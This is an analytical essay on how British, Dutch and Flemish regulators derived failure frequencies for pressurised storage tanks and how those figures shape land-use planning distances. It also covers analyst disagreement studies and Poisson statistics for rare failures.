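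HSE assigns spherical tanks the median of 4 cpm. In 2010 a reviewer at its laboratory thought a sphere's supporting legs might give it one more way to fail, found no firm evidence, and recommended the higher value as a precaution. Doubling a rate because of a suspicion is defensible when people live nearby, and HSE states openly that it did so.

The document also gives a rate for one tank striking and destroying another. HSE assumes that half of all catastrophic failures would drive the vessel into its neighbour, and that a quarter of these impacts would destroy the neighbour. One eighth of catastrophic failures would therefore destroy both tanks, a rate of 0.25 cpm. HSE calls this "very much an estimate" and tells assessors to seek advice if it dominates the result. That warning is useful because 0.25 cpm looks as solid in a spreadsheet as a rate based on counted failures.

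Assessors can compare HSE's choice with a long list of values from other sources in the same document, many of them around 6 cpm. The value 6.5 cpm appears five times, in three safety studies, a set of risk data and a company guideline. HSE notes that one of these comes from Smith and Warwick's data. The others very probably do too, since two failures in 310,000 vessel-years give 6.5 cpm, so all five values very probably rest on the same two failures. The list also gives 6 cpm for the COVO study, although the authorities in the Netherlands took 1 cpm from it.

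Two reviews in 2006, one by Keeley and Prinja at HSE's laboratory and the other by Nussey, recommended that HSE keep its vessel rates. Nussey found them "soundly based and justified". HSE derived the rates for advice on land use and did not originally intend them for the safety reports that operators write. HSE's *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2017) repeats this warning.

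### How Flanders got from 13 failures to 2

Flemish analysts, like the Dutch, needed frequencies for safety reports, and their first handbook appeared in 1994. Its vessel figure came from Smith and Warwick's data after the consultancy Technica had screened them. An internal document of the risk management firm DNV records the result of that screening.

Technica kept only catastrophic failures and leaks in the vessel itself, up to the first flange on each pipe. This left 44 leaks and two failures in which the contents escaped at once or through a hole wider than 150 mm. Two failures in 310,000 vessel-years is 6.5 cpm, which became the Flemish frequency for instantaneous failure. Because the rate is based on only two failures, the Flemish document gives a wide confidence interval.

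Another analyst could check whether a failure occurred before or after the first flange, so dropping 11 of the 13 failures on that basis is quite different from dropping seven or so because they seem irrelevant. The first flange is also the right boundary for a risk calculation that gives pipes their own frequencies, as the Flemish one does.

The next change, in 2004, was harder to check. The Flemish government merged the 1994 handbook with a revision from 2002, and the new edition split the 6.5 cpm between a sudden burst (5 per cent, or 0.3 cpm) and a release lasting ten minutes (95 per cent, or 6.2 cpm). The only reason given was that the split was "based on experience", with no indication of whose experience or of what. The survey contained only two large releases, so the 5 per cent could not have come from counting vessel failures.

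### What the 2009 handbook changed

In 2007 the inspection company SGS finished a project to update the frequencies, and the Flemish government then consulted safety experts and the companies concerned. The resulting handbook, the Vlaamse overheid's *Handboek Faalfrequenties 2009* (2009), replaced the split of 5 to 95, a judgement with no stated basis, with an equal one. The Dutch split is also equal, but for a different reason. The Flemish split came from counting the two large releases in the survey, one of which was clearly a burst, while officials thought the other was more like an outflow over ten minutes.

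This raised the burst rate tenfold, from 0.3 to 3.2 cpm, without changing the total. For storage tanks, however, officials then divided every rate by ten, which brought the burst rate back to 0.32 cpm. According to the Vlaamse overheid, officials treated the survey as one of process vessels because it consists mainly of steam vessels, and they assigned 6.5 cpm to process vessels. Analysts in Flanders also used a Dutch screening method to select the installations on a site that need a full risk calculation, under which storage installations get a tenth of the weight of process installations. Officials lowered the storage frequency by the same factor "to stay in line" with that method.

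A weight in a screening method saves work. If it is somewhat wrong, the analyst examines a few tanks too many or too few. A failure frequency determines the calculated risk at people's houses, so a factor of ten needs much better support when it is applied to a frequency. Consistency between the two steps is a reasonable aim, but officials could also have achieved it by changing the weight.

The handbook reduced the frequency for buried storage tanks further, to 30 per cent of that for tanks above ground, because the soil protects them from fire. It took the 30 per cent from the Purple Book. But the above-ground frequency hardly included fire-heated explosions, because Smith and Warwick had left out vessels exposed to flames and the Flemish document attributes both of the large releases to overloading. HSE handles burial more sensibly by setting the rate of fire-heated explosions to zero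 and leaving the rate of cold failures at 2 cpm.

The 2009 leak rates combine two sources. The total of 140 cpm comes from the 44 leaks in the screened survey, but the split by hole size comes from a formula fitted to data that HSE published in 1997, which the Flemish document elsewhere treats as offshore data. The formula assigns 84 per cent of the total to holes of up to 10 mm. This leaves process vessels with 22 cpm for all larger holes, although the survey had 61 cpm for holes of 25 mm or more.

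The likely explanation is that Smith and Warwick missed many pinhole leaks. If so, their total is too low for a formula that starts at holes 0.1 mm wide, and the handbook understates how often large leaks occur. Officials distrusted the formula for small leaks and, to be cautious, told analysts to assume a diameter of 10 mm instead of the formula's average of 2 mm, which makes the hole's area 25 times as large.

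Flemish analysts must use the handbook's frequencies rather than any others in the literature. An operator who wants a lower one must go through a published list of causes and show which safety measure deals with each. The Vlaamse overheid lets a good organisational measure cut a cause's contribution to a tenth, and a good technical measure to a twentieth. Failures of unknown cause stay in the total, and the frequency may never fall below a tenth of the default. For pressure vessels, 24 per cent of the failures in the screened survey have no known cause. Based on those shares, an operator who eliminated every known cause could reduce the frequency only to about a quarter of the default. The officials themselves divided the frequency for storage by ten without any such analysis.

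*New Manual for Risk Calculations in Flanders* (Imbrechts, 2019) describes the manual that succeeded the 2009 handbook. The Flemish government published it in April 2017 and required it for new permit applications from that August. It covers the whole calculation, including the failure frequencies. The government commissioned it mainly because companies had obtained a permit by having a second expert redo the calculations, with a much lower result. One of the supporting studies covered failure frequencies, but most of the work was getting four experts to calculate the same cases in the same way.

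### The two chains side by side

| Britain: chlorine tanks | Type of step | Flanders: pressure vessels | Type of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 failures in 310,000 vessel-years: 42 cpm | Count | 13 failures in 310,000 vessel-years: 42 cpm | Count |
| Inspector drops failures thought irrelevant: 20 cpm | Judgement | Only large releases from the vessel itself, 2 failures: 6.5 cpm (1994) | Definition |
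| Division by ten for high standards: 2 cpm | Judgement | Split of 5 to 95 between burst and ten-minute release: 0.3 and 6.2 cpm (2004) | Judgement |
| Panel review, with defects put at 1 cpm | Judgement | Equal split, from one burst and one slower release: 3.2 and 3.2 cpm (2009, process vessels) | Count of two, sorted by judgement |
| Outside events added at 1 cpm: 2 cpm in total | Judgement | Division by ten for storage tanks: 0.32 and 0.32 cpm (2009) | Judgement |

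Only the top row comes from Smith and Warwick's count. Below it, the largest reduction with a checkable basis is the Flemish step from 13 failures to two, which is a matter of definition. The British and Flemish chains also each include a division by exactly ten, as does the COVO study. HSE's inspectors justified it by high standards and the Flemish officials by a screening method, while the COVO analysts gave no reason. People tend to choose ten when they are confident that a number should be much lower but have no way to tell how much.

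### The case for lowering the rate, and by how much

Modern chlorine storage tanks face milder conditions than old steam boilers did, and they differ in other ways too. Since the 1960s, engineers have become better at making welds and finding bad ones, and chlorine users have strong reasons to inspect their tanks. A regulator who ignored these differences and used 42 cpm would greatly exaggerate the danger and needlessly keep land empty.

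A 1983 survey by the British LPG trade association also supports a lower rate. It found no catastrophic failures in 280,000 vessel-years among its members' tanks. The expected number would be about 12 at 42 cpm, nearly two at the Flemish 6.5 cpm, and about 0.6 at HSE's 2 cpm. The survey is therefore strong evidence against 42 cpm and weak evidence against 6.5 cpm, but it does not help in choosing between 2 cpm and any lower rate.

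HSE used the survey to calculate that the failure rate was below 2.5 cpm. It later extended the survey to 1992, assuming there had still been no failures, and got 0.94 cpm. It nevertheless kept 2 cpm for LPG, because 95 per cent of the tanks in the survey held less than a tonne and larger vessels might behave differently. This was a sound decision, and one of the few in either chain where officials recorded both the evidence and their reason for departing from it.

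There is little evidence on the size of the adjustment, and some of it suggests a factor smaller than ten. The Vlaamse overheid reports Whittle's 1993 estimates for LPG tanks, in which X-raying all the welds instead of a tenth of them would cut catastrophic ruptures by 30 per cent, and heat treatment to relieve stress in the steel would cut them by 25 per cent. Together, these two demanding quality measures would halve the ruptures. Other differences between boilers and tanks could add to that, but nobody seems to have listed them and shown that they multiply to ten.

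The same Flemish document contains an awkward result for chlorine. Arulanantham and Reeves found in 1981 that vessels storing toxic liquids leaked ten times as often as process vessels holding other products. Their comparison covers leaks rather than bursts, and people may be more likely to report a leak of something poisonous. Still, HSE's inspectors divided the failure frequency by ten for a tank of toxic liquid when a published comparison from the same period suggested that such tanks leaked more often than others.

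The causes of the two large releases weaken the case for a big reduction a little further. Most of the cracks in the survey may have little relevance to storage tanks, but both vessels that lost their contents failed by overloading, which can also happen to a storage tank if, for example, someone overfills it and the relief valve does not open. Whether that happens less often than in a steam plant depends more on valves and operators than on the quality of the steel.

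A better answer would need a new count. HSE's *The major accident failure rates project* describes a joint British and Dutch effort, with RIVM as a partner, to find out whether the generic rates can feasibly be updated. The project has to combine data on accidents in which a dangerous substance escaped with the number of tanks, pipes and other items among which those accidents happened. Smith and Warwick had both kinds of data for vessels in service between 1962 and 1978.

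## How far published frequencies differ and what that does to a planning decision

Published failure frequencies for the same kind of pressure vessel differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Logtenberg showed this in a 1998 review of more than 180 sources for TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research. The default frequencies in the Purple Book, published a year later, are at or near the bottom of Logtenberg's ranges.

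| Release from a pressure vessel | Lowest published (cpm) | Median (cpm) | Highest (cpm) | Purple Book default (cpm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole contents at once | 0.5 | 10 | 510 | 0.5 |
| Large continuous release | 0.04 | 50 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Small leak | 50 | 100 | 700 | 10 |

The Dutch default for a sudden release equals the lowest figure Logtenberg found, and the default for a small leak is a fifth of the lowest figure for small leaks. For a large continuous release, at least one source gave a lower rate than the Dutch default, but the default is still only a hundredth of the median.

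The ranges show that the Dutch defaults were far from most published figures, which is a good reason to ask for the argument behind them. This does not prove that the defaults are too low by a factor of 20 or 100, because a median of published figures gives every source the same weight, whether its compilers counted failures over hundreds of thousands of vessel-years or took a number from somebody else's table. Logtenberg found that sources had copied data from one another, and a figure repeated in ten handbooks counts ten times in the median.

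The medians for the two large releases add up to 60 cpm, which lies between the uncorrected rates of 42 and 70 cpm from the two British counts of steam vessels. This may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if many compilers had passed on broad counts of vessel failures without reducing them much to allow for better steel or milder service.

### What the gap between Britain and the Netherlands consists of

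The Dutch advisory council on dangerous substances complained in 2010 that Dutch failure frequencies were about a tenth of those used elsewhere, especially in Britain. The gap is easier to judge when split into parts, and a 20-tonne propane tank is a convenient example.

HSE gives 2 cpm for catastrophic failure and 5 cpm for a 50 mm hole, a total of 7 cpm. The Dutch total for the two large releases is 1 cpm. The hole belongs in the comparison because liquid propane would escape through it at roughly 30 kilograms a second and empty the tank in about eleven minutes, which is nearly the same event as the Dutch ten-minute release. A 100-tonne tank would take almost an hour to empty through the same hole, so the two events would no longer match.

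| Part of the total | HSE (cpm) | Netherlands (cpm) | Difference (cpm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst from a defect in the vessel | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Burst from outside events | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 mm hole, or release in ten minutes | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| **Total** | **7** | **1** | **6** |

Three quarters of the difference comes from the last kind of release, which neither country counted. HSE's inspectors used judgement to divide leaks among standard hole sizes, while Dutch experts split 1 cpm in half. The Dutch figure also depends on a decision about where to enter an accident in the tables. The provincial manual at first assigned 10 cpm to a 50 mm hole, which would have made the Dutch total 11 cpm, higher than the British one.

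Outside events account for another 1 cpm, which HSE includes and RIVM's current rules leave out. If the Dutch default already covers such events, as RIVM said in 2011, the zero in the table is wrong, but nobody knows what number should replace it.

The countries' frequencies for the remaining case, a burst from a defect, are close. If HSE's "catastrophic failure" also covers a vessel that empties over several minutes, both are 1 cpm.

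The source data explain very little of the gap between countries. Dutch analysts relied on older surveys, one of which gave 70 cpm, and the British started from 42 cpm, yet the Dutch ended with the lower frequency. The reductions were of similar size. The Dutch frequency is a seventieth of that older count, HSE's frequency for vessel defects is a forty-second of its count, and the Flemish frequency for storage tanks is about a sixty-fifth. These reductions explain why all three countries' frequencies are far below the raw counts and below Logtenberg's medians, but most of the difference between countries comes from decisions about which leaks and which causes to include.

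Nussey's 2006 comparison of British and Dutch data includes a column of "complete" Dutch values, which add the Purple Book's surcharge for operating errors and outside impact. The surcharge raises the Dutch total for the two large releases from 1 to 11 cpm, which makes the British 7 cpm seem moderate. But the surcharge was a penalty, as Atsma explained in the 2011 letter to parliament, so the 11 cpm is not an estimate of failure frequency. The column therefore doesn't support the idea that the two countries agree once everything is included.

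In the same letter, the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Milieu attributed the difference between the Dutch and British frequencies to expert judgement in interpreting the historical data and translating them to modern technology. Atsma said that the council had not shown the Dutch frequencies to be wrong, and that RIVM had reservations about the British ones. These points are fair, but they also mean that the government defended its own judgements by observing that the British figures were judgements too.

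Bragatto, Ansaldi and Delle Site (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *A Pooled Knowledge Basis on Pressure Equipment Failures to Improve Risk Management*, an Italian study. They compared the British, Dutch, Flemish and American frequencies with older surveys and some new Italian data, counting only failures in which something escaped. They found a general improvement since the 1960s. They also found that the recent British values were systematically higher than the Dutch and Flemish ones, and attributed this to national approaches, with the British being more cautious.

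Italian data gave some support to both the HSE and the Dutch frequencies. Inspection records from Emilia-Romagna, covering about 46,000 items of pressure equipment over five years, seemed to support HSE's. But the small failures in those records included major defects found at routine checks, and there were too few catastrophic failures to draw conclusions from. Provisional figures for small LPG tanks showed ten major failures in a decade among 1.6 million tanks, or about 0.6 cpm, which is closer to the Dutch value. Bragatto and colleagues warned that these tanks are simple, highly standardised and mostly domestic, so they are probably more reliable than industrial equipment.

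### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

National tables are one source of disagreement, and analysts are another. The European Commission paid for a large experiment on differences between analysts, the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from six countries analysed the same plant, each with its own methods. The teams included HSE's own assessment unit, TNO, the French institute INERIS and the consultancy Det Norske Veritas. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) is the project's final report.

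The plant stored ammonia in a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes and ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each, and had a ship terminal, a pipeline and a station for road tankers. All the teams visited it once and received the same documents and answers to their questions. One team judged likelihood by counting the independent failures that would have to coincide, so only six gave frequencies. The organisers compared those for eleven accidents, found very large differences, and asked the teams to calculate again with common assumptions, such as a length of ten metres for every pipe and two pressurised tanks in use.

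| Accident | Range in the first round (cpm) | Highest ÷ lowest | Range with common assumptions (cpm) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 0.02 to 400 | 20,000 | 0.8 to 4.6 | 6 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 0.5 to 13 | 26 | 0.4 to 13 | 33 |
| Rupture of a road tanker's tank | 0.0015 to 0.23 | 150 | 0.0015 to 4.7 | 3,100 |
| Break or disconnection of a road tanker's loading arm | 0.15 to 3,700 | 25,000 | 0.15 to 2,100 | 14,000 |

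Almost all of the difference between the pipe estimates arose because the teams had interpreted the question differently. They had assumed lengths between 10 and 900 metres, and one assumed the pipe was in use for only 20 hours a year. Once they all calculated the failure of the same pipe, the highest estimate was six times the lowest.

Common assumptions did not bring the teams' results for the pressurised tanks closer together. In the second round, three teams gave 1 cpm, which is 0.5 cpm for each of two tanks, the same as the Purple Book's default for a sudden release. Another team gave 13 cpm, using 6.5 cpm per tank, the rate on which the Flemish frequencies are based, and probably several of the values in HSE's list. The factor of 13 between professional teams assessing the same tanks probably arose because they took their numbers from different national traditions.

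For the loading arm, one team split the accident into four events: a mechanical break, the truck moving by accident, a defective flange and a badly made connection. Generic data existed only for the mechanical break, so the team estimated the other three by judgement. Those estimates dominated its result of 2,100 cpm, while no other team's figure was above 6 cpm. Lauridsen and colleagues call this assessment exceptionally pessimistic, and it may be, but trucks do drive off while connected. A team that left such events out because no table listed them would have had a poor reason for its low figure.

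Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that common assumptions had cut the range to one or two orders of magnitude, except for the loading arm. But in their own summary, the highest frequency was still more than 200 times the lowest for four of the eleven accidents. The largest difference after the loading arm was for the road tanker's tank, where one team's second estimate was more than 600 times its first.

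The teams' consequence estimates also differed because they did not agree on what the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank meant. Some took it to be the release of the whole contents into the air. Others assumed that the inner tank broke but the concrete wall around it held the liquid, so that only vapour escaped, and one team assumed a hole in 40 per cent of the roof. Estimates of the distance at which the cloud could still kill one person in a hundred ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres. When Lauridsen and colleagues rated the sources of uncertainty by their effect on the calculated risk, only the definition of the accident got the top score. The frequencies for pressurised tanks and loading arms came just below it.

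They used "operational" uncertainty to mean the part of the spread that comes from analysts' choices of database, model and simplification, as opposed to facts that nobody knows. Most of the causes they found for the differences in frequency were operational. The range an analyst reports for a frequency normally covers the scatter within one data source but not the variation that would come from choosing another source. They cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's stated error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' central estimates. This is a direct measurement of false precision, since the teams were more confident in their numbers than they could have been if they had seen one another's.

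In the first round, the six teams largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely, even where their frequency estimates were thousands of times apart. All six ranked the rupture of a road tanker's tank among the least likely. This agreement supports using such calculations to decide which part of a plant to improve first, where only the order matters. The support is limited, because the team that raised its estimate for the road tanker in the second round then ranked it fourth most likely of the eleven accidents.

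### What agreement looks like when everyone uses the same table

In *Benchmark risk analysis models*, Ale, Golbach and colleagues (2002) compared five sets of methods and software on an invented plant at a randomly chosen place in the Netherlands. The plant had vessels and pipes, flammable and toxic substances, and liquids and gases, to cover most of what a real analysis would involve. Participants had to follow the official coloured books, including the Purple Book's frequencies. The exercise led the Dutch government to prescribe one program.

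All five departed from the books in places, because of their software, for convenience or on principle. They still differed little in the frequencies and consequences of accidents that the books describe, and more where the books give less guidance. The final results were mostly within a factor of ten. Ale and colleagues considered this a tremendous improvement on earlier exercises and thought further progress would be difficult unless the books became a legal requirement.

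That factor of ten remained even though the participants took their frequencies from the same book, which mostly removed the largest source of disagreement in the ASSURANCE project. Together, the two exercises suggest that a common table makes risk estimates agree much more closely, and that the estimates are then about as reliable as the table.

The advisory council found the same weakness in calculations for transport. *QRA*, a report the Adviesraad Gevaarlijke Stoffen published before its 2010 complaint, examined TNO's calculation for shipping ammonia by inland barge, which the government had called a promising alternative to rail. The council could not check the work from the documentation, so it asked TNO for a list of the inputs. TNO had assumed barges with about half the load of those in service, which doubles the number of voyages, and the council could not find out why. It had the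 risks recalculated with two other programs and found significant differences that still needed explaining. A minister choosing between rail and water for ammonia needs the comparison to be right, and the council thought results might be far from reality.

### From a frequency to a line on the map

A simple model shows how differences in frequency turn into distances. Suppose that an unprotected person x metres from a tank has a chance of dying in a large release of

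**10^(−x/500)**

so the chance is 1 beside the tank, 0.1 at 500 metres and 0.01 at a kilometre. If large releases happen with a total frequency of F cpm, the individual risk at x metres is F × 10^(−x/500) cpm. Setting this equal to the Dutch limit of 1 cpm and solving for x gives

**x = 500 × log₁₀ F**

The model is invented. It treats every large release as equally deadly, although a burst and a 50 mm hole differ in how deadly they are, and it leaves out small leaks, which matter only near the tank.

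| Source of the frequency | Total for large releases (cpm) | Distance of the one-in-a-million line (m) | Land inside the line (hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple Book | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Critics of the COVO study | 3 | about 240 | 18 |
| HSE | 7 | about 420 | 56 |
| Purple Book with the surcharge | 11 | about 520 | 85 |
| Medians of the TNO review | 60 | about 890 | 248 |

For the same tank, with the same contents and the same chance of killing a neighbour, using the Dutch figure rules out no land for housing, while using the medians rules out about two and a half square kilometres.

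The first row would stay the same with any other fire model, weather data or curve for the effect of heat on people. Individual risk is a frequency multiplied by a chance of death, and that chance is at most one, so a total of 1 cpm from one vessel can never produce a risk above 1 cpm. The legal limit for houses happens to be 1 cpm as well. Under the Dutch default, the large releases from a single pressurised tank can therefore never put a house over the limit on their own, however close the house is and however much the tank holds.

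Ten identical tanks have a total frequency of 10 cpm on the Dutch figure, which puts the line at 500 metres, and 70 cpm on HSE's, which puts it at about 920. The gap between the countries is still about 420 metres, because in this model multiplying the frequency by seven always moves the line by the same distance. For a large site, the choice of figure affects how wide the zone is, while for a single tank it determines whether there is a zone at all.

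The gap also depends on how quickly the risk falls with distance. If the chance of death fell tenfold over a kilometre instead of 500 metres, every distance in the table would double. Uijt de Haag and colleagues describe this effect in real Dutch calculations. The prescribed method represents a tank by three releases and a pipeline often by one, so the calculated risk may hardly change over hundreds of metres. A small change in a failure frequency then changes the risk at any given house only slightly, but it can move the contour a long way, and the legal test uses the contour. They concluded that the method needed to become more consistent, so that similar situations give similar outcomes.

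The ASSURANCE teams produced risk contours for their ammonia plant. Five sets of results were comparable, and for these Lauridsen and colleagues replaced each contour with a circle of the same area.

| Contour | Smallest radius (m) | Average radius (m) | Largest radius (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a hundred thousand per year | 125 | 615 | 1,310 |
| One in a million per year | 820 | 1,179 | 1,676 |

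The radius of the one-in-a-million contour varies only by a factor of two, although some of the frequencies differ a thousandfold. Part of the reason is that risk falls exponentially with distance, so multiplying a frequency adds only a modest number of metres to the radius. Another part is presumably that a site's risk is a sum over many accidents, so one extreme frequency need not dominate it. The difference in land area is still large, with the smallest circle covering 2.1 square kilometres and the largest 8.8.

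The teams agreed less closer to the plant, where the radius of the one-in-a-hundred-thousand contour, then the Dutch criterion for existing installations, varied by a factor of ten. Their estimates of how many people a single accident might kill varied even more, from 20 to 2,000 at a frequency of one in a hundred thousand per year. The organisers had invented a dense population near the plant so that such differences would show up. All the teams that calculated this risk put the plant above the Dutch guideline, so their disagreement would not have changed the answer to that one question.

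Christou, Nivolianitou and colleagues used these results in *Implications of the uncertainties present in risk assessment of chemical installations* (2001) to compare three ways of planning land use: by consequences alone, by individual risk, and by individual risk together with the risk of many deaths. They concluded that uncertainty in both frequencies and consequences significantly affected the decisions. Planning by consequences alone is still subject to uncertainty. For the rupture of a pressurised ammonia tank, the ASSURANCE teams' estimates of the distance at which one person in a hundred would die ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres, although the calculation used no failure frequency.

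Some countries use frequencies as a filter. According to Bragatto and colleagues, authorities in France and Italy look mainly at the possible consequences of accidents, but consider only those that are likely enough, typically more than one in a million per year. The researchers suspect that errors in frequency do even more damage there than in a full risk calculation. For example, a burst passes the filter at HSE's 2 cpm, so the planner must account for its whole danger zone, but at the Dutch 0.5 cpm the planner can ignore that zone entirely. In the model above, by contrast, the line moves gradually as the frequency changes.

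### The Dutch reply: the distances are similar anyway

Atsma responded to the complaint that Dutch frequencies were ten times too low by arguing that comparisons should be wider, because frequencies are only one input. Atsma added that recent benchmark studies of Britain, France and Belgium had found largely similar safety distances between hazardous sites and vulnerable buildings.

This is a good reply to the worry that Dutch residents are less well protected. People are protected by their distance from the tank, and a country can arrive at the same distance by combining a low frequency with a severe fire model, or a high frequency with a lenient rule about what may be built. Lauridsen and colleagues similarly warn against comparing national methods without asking which accidents each one includes, what restrictions follow and what happens when a site fails the criterion.

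Matching distances do not answer the complaint about the frequencies. If the distances match while one input differs by a factor of ten, some other input must differ in the opposite direction, and then either the errors cancel or the two countries are answering different questions. Neither possibility makes 1 cpm a sound estimate. The cancellation would also hold only for the cases the studies compared. The model above suggests that the result should depend on the site, because the British and Dutch figures give fairly similar zones for ten tanks and completely different ones for a single tank.

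France adds little support, because French planners work mainly from consequences, so similar French distances are very weak evidence of how often tanks fail. Lauridsen and colleagues had also found in their own results that planning by consequences usually produces longer distances than planning by risk, which fits poorly with the reported similarity. Atsma quoted no distances that would settle the matter.

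The frequencies also have uses in which nothing compensates for an error in them. When a government compares transport by barge with transport by train, or a company decides whether a better valve is worth its price, an error in the failure rate directly affects the result. A failure rate that gives acceptable distances around storage tanks because other errors in the calculation offset its own may give poor results in those comparisons.

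Atsma also argued that uncertainty is not unusual, since flood and financial risks have it too. That is true, which is why its size matters. The Dutch rule compares one number with one limit, and Atsma did not say in the reply how far the number might be wrong.

### Which way to err

When the evidence supports a range of values, someone has to choose one. HSE's stated policy is to use a "cautious best estimate". Its assessors aim for the most realistic value and, when the evidence is unclear, lean towards overstating the risk.

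Nussey's reason for leaning towards caution in planning decisions was that optimistic errors are hard to reverse. If a regulator overstates the risk, some land stays empty, and the regulator can release it later when better data arrive. If the regulator understates it, people build houses, and better data then show that several hundred families live too close to a tank. Moving them is expensive and politically very unpleasant.

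Some Dutch LPG filling stations stood too close to houses by the official distances. In 2005 the government had agreed with the LPG industry that road tankers would be fitted with a heat-resistant coating, which makes a fireball less likely. When asked why the government was reducing the distances before all the tankers had the coating, Atsma answered that clearing up sites that would soon meet the standard would waste public money. The longer distances stayed in force for new buildings near existing stations until the law guaranteed the coating. The government thus asked for more caution where nobody had built yet, in line with Nussey's argument.

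Caution also has drawbacks. In a crowded country, keeping land empty means fewer homes, and the people who lose out will never know that a failure frequency was the cause. Caution can accumulate from one step of an analysis to the next, as it may have done in the chlorine fault tree that HSE rejected. Cautious estimates are also less useful for comparing dangers, because the analyst may have been more cautious about one than another.

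It is also unclear how cautious HSE's vessel figure is. The usual 2 cpm is the lowest value in HSE's own range, and Logtenberg's median for a sudden release was 10 cpm. HSE's figure is cautious mainly compared with the Dutch one. Bragatto and colleagues still thought HSE's values suitable for authorities that want a conservative approach, at least until Italy has enough inspection data to derive its own.

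The Dutch method is also meant to be conservative, but Uijt de Haag and colleagues concede that some of its historic choices were not. When RIVM derives new frequencies, it now reports a central estimate and a 95 per cent upper confidence limit, and uses the upper limit where possible. This is clearer and better than adding caution by feel. But the rule applies only to new frequencies, and nobody has rederived the 1 cpm for pressurised tanks.

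Raising that figure would be difficult even with good evidence. Uijt de Haag and colleagues note that because the limit has the force of law, any change in the calculated risk may have large financial consequences, and someone has to survey the effects on land use before the model can change. Atsma wanted the inputs to change at most once in five years, so that decisions would last. Stability helps people who build houses or factories, but a frequency that is too low is harder to correct than one that is too high. Lowering a frequency frees land and puts no existing house in breach of the law, but raising one, from 1 to 7 cpm for example, could put houses inside the contour that were legal when their owners bought them. The longer a low figure stays in use, the more people build in reliance on it, and the more harm a correction would do if the figure proved wrong.

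## What counts of rare failures can establish

Checking whether a failure frequency is too low requires a count of burst tanks and of the total years that tanks were in service. Bursts are so rare that chance has a large effect on the count. One country could easily record no bursts in a decade while another with identical tanks records two. Statisticians can work out how far chance may have moved a count, and this uncertainty limits what any survey of tanks can show.

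### Two failures in 310,000 vessel-years

Assume that every vessel in a class has the same chance of failing in any year, and that one failure does not make another more or less likely. Call the rate λ (lambda), in failures per vessel-year, and the exposure T, in vessel-years. The expected number of failures is λT. The actual number varies by chance, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability of counting exactly n:

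**P(n) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^n ÷ n!**

Here e is about 2.718, and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, with 0! equal to 1.

Smith and Warwick's survey of British pressure vessels covered 310,000 vessel-years and recorded two large releases. If the true rate of large releases were 1 cpm, the expected number would be 0.31, and the formula would give a 73 per cent chance of no releases, 23 per cent of one, and 4 per cent of two or more.

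The best estimate of the rate, n/T, is 6.5 cpm. To find an upper bound, the analyst raises λ until a count of two or fewer would have only a 5 per cent chance, which happens when λT is 6.3 and λ is 20 cpm. For a lower bound, the analyst reduces λ until a count of two or more would have only a 5 per cent chance, which happens at 1.1 cpm. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is therefore 1.1 to 20 cpm. At 99 per cent confidence, the range is 0.33 to 30 cpm, and the top is ninety times the bottom.

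The table repeats the calculation for other counts in a survey of the same size.

| Failures counted | Best estimate (cpm) | 5th to 95th percentile (cpm) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 9.7 | – |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.17 to 15 | 92 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 1.1 to 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 16 | 6.4 to 34 | 5 |
| 13 | 42 | 25 to 67 | 2.7 |

HSE's 2 cpm lies within the range for two failures, and the Dutch 1 cpm lies just below that range but well inside the 99 per cent range. The survey cannot rule out either figure with much confidence, but it does not support them, because the counts fit 10 cpm better than 1 cpm. The Flemish rate of 3.2 cpm for the sudden burst of a process vessel rests on one failure, so chance alone leaves it uncertain by a factor of about ninety.

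The last row of the table shows that a confidence interval leaves out uncertainty about which failures to count. Smith and Warwick classed 13 failures as catastrophic, and Flemish analysts kept two of them. The ranges for 13 failures and for two do not overlap, so the decision about what to count changed the rate more than chance plausibly could.

The interval also assumes that all the vessels fail at the same constant rate. Real surveys mix old and new vessels, careful and careless owners, and good and bad batches of steel. The average rate may still be right for the mixture but wrong for a new tank on a well-run site, and the interval does not show by how much.

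### When nothing has failed

With no failures, n/T is zero, which nobody believes. The Poisson formula still gives an upper limit. The probability of counting no failures is e^(−λT), so the analyst looks for the rate at which this probability falls to 1 − C, where C is the chosen confidence level:

**upper limit = −ln(1 − C) ÷ T**

The logarithm is 3.0 for 95 per cent confidence and 0.69 for 50 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a rate is below 1 cpm, engineers therefore need about 3 million vessel-years without a failure. Smith and Warwick's 20,000 vessels would take 150 years to accumulate that many.

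Even a good fleet could easily fail this test. If its true rate were 0.5 cpm, half the limit, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3 million vessel-years without a failure. For an 80 per cent chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about one-thirteenth of the limit.

The 95 per cent means that fewer than one survey in twenty would find no failures if the rate were above the limit. An analyst can read it as a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the limit only by assuming, before the survey, that all rates are equally likely. That assumption makes a rate between 1,000 and 2,000 cpm a thousand times as likely as one between 1 and 2 cpm, which is implausible for steel tanks.

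### The dispute over LPG tanks

LPG tanks are the best case for these methods because there are tens of millions of them and they very rarely burst. Yet analysts have derived failure rates for them that differ by a factor of more than seventy.

The British trade survey found no failures in 280,000 vessel-years. HSE took from it a limit of 2.5 cpm, which is the formula's result at 50 per cent confidence. If the true rate were 2.5 cpm, half of all surveys of that size would find no failures, so the survey was weak evidence that the rate was below 2.5 cpm. The 95 per cent limit is 10.7 cpm. HSE's later figure of 0.94 cpm matches about 740,000 vessel-years at the same 50 per cent confidence.

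Sooby and Tolchard gave a far lower figure, 0.027 cpm, for LPG tanks in Europe. The formula gives this value for about 26 million failure-free vessel-years, again at 50 per cent confidence, so they probably derived it that way.

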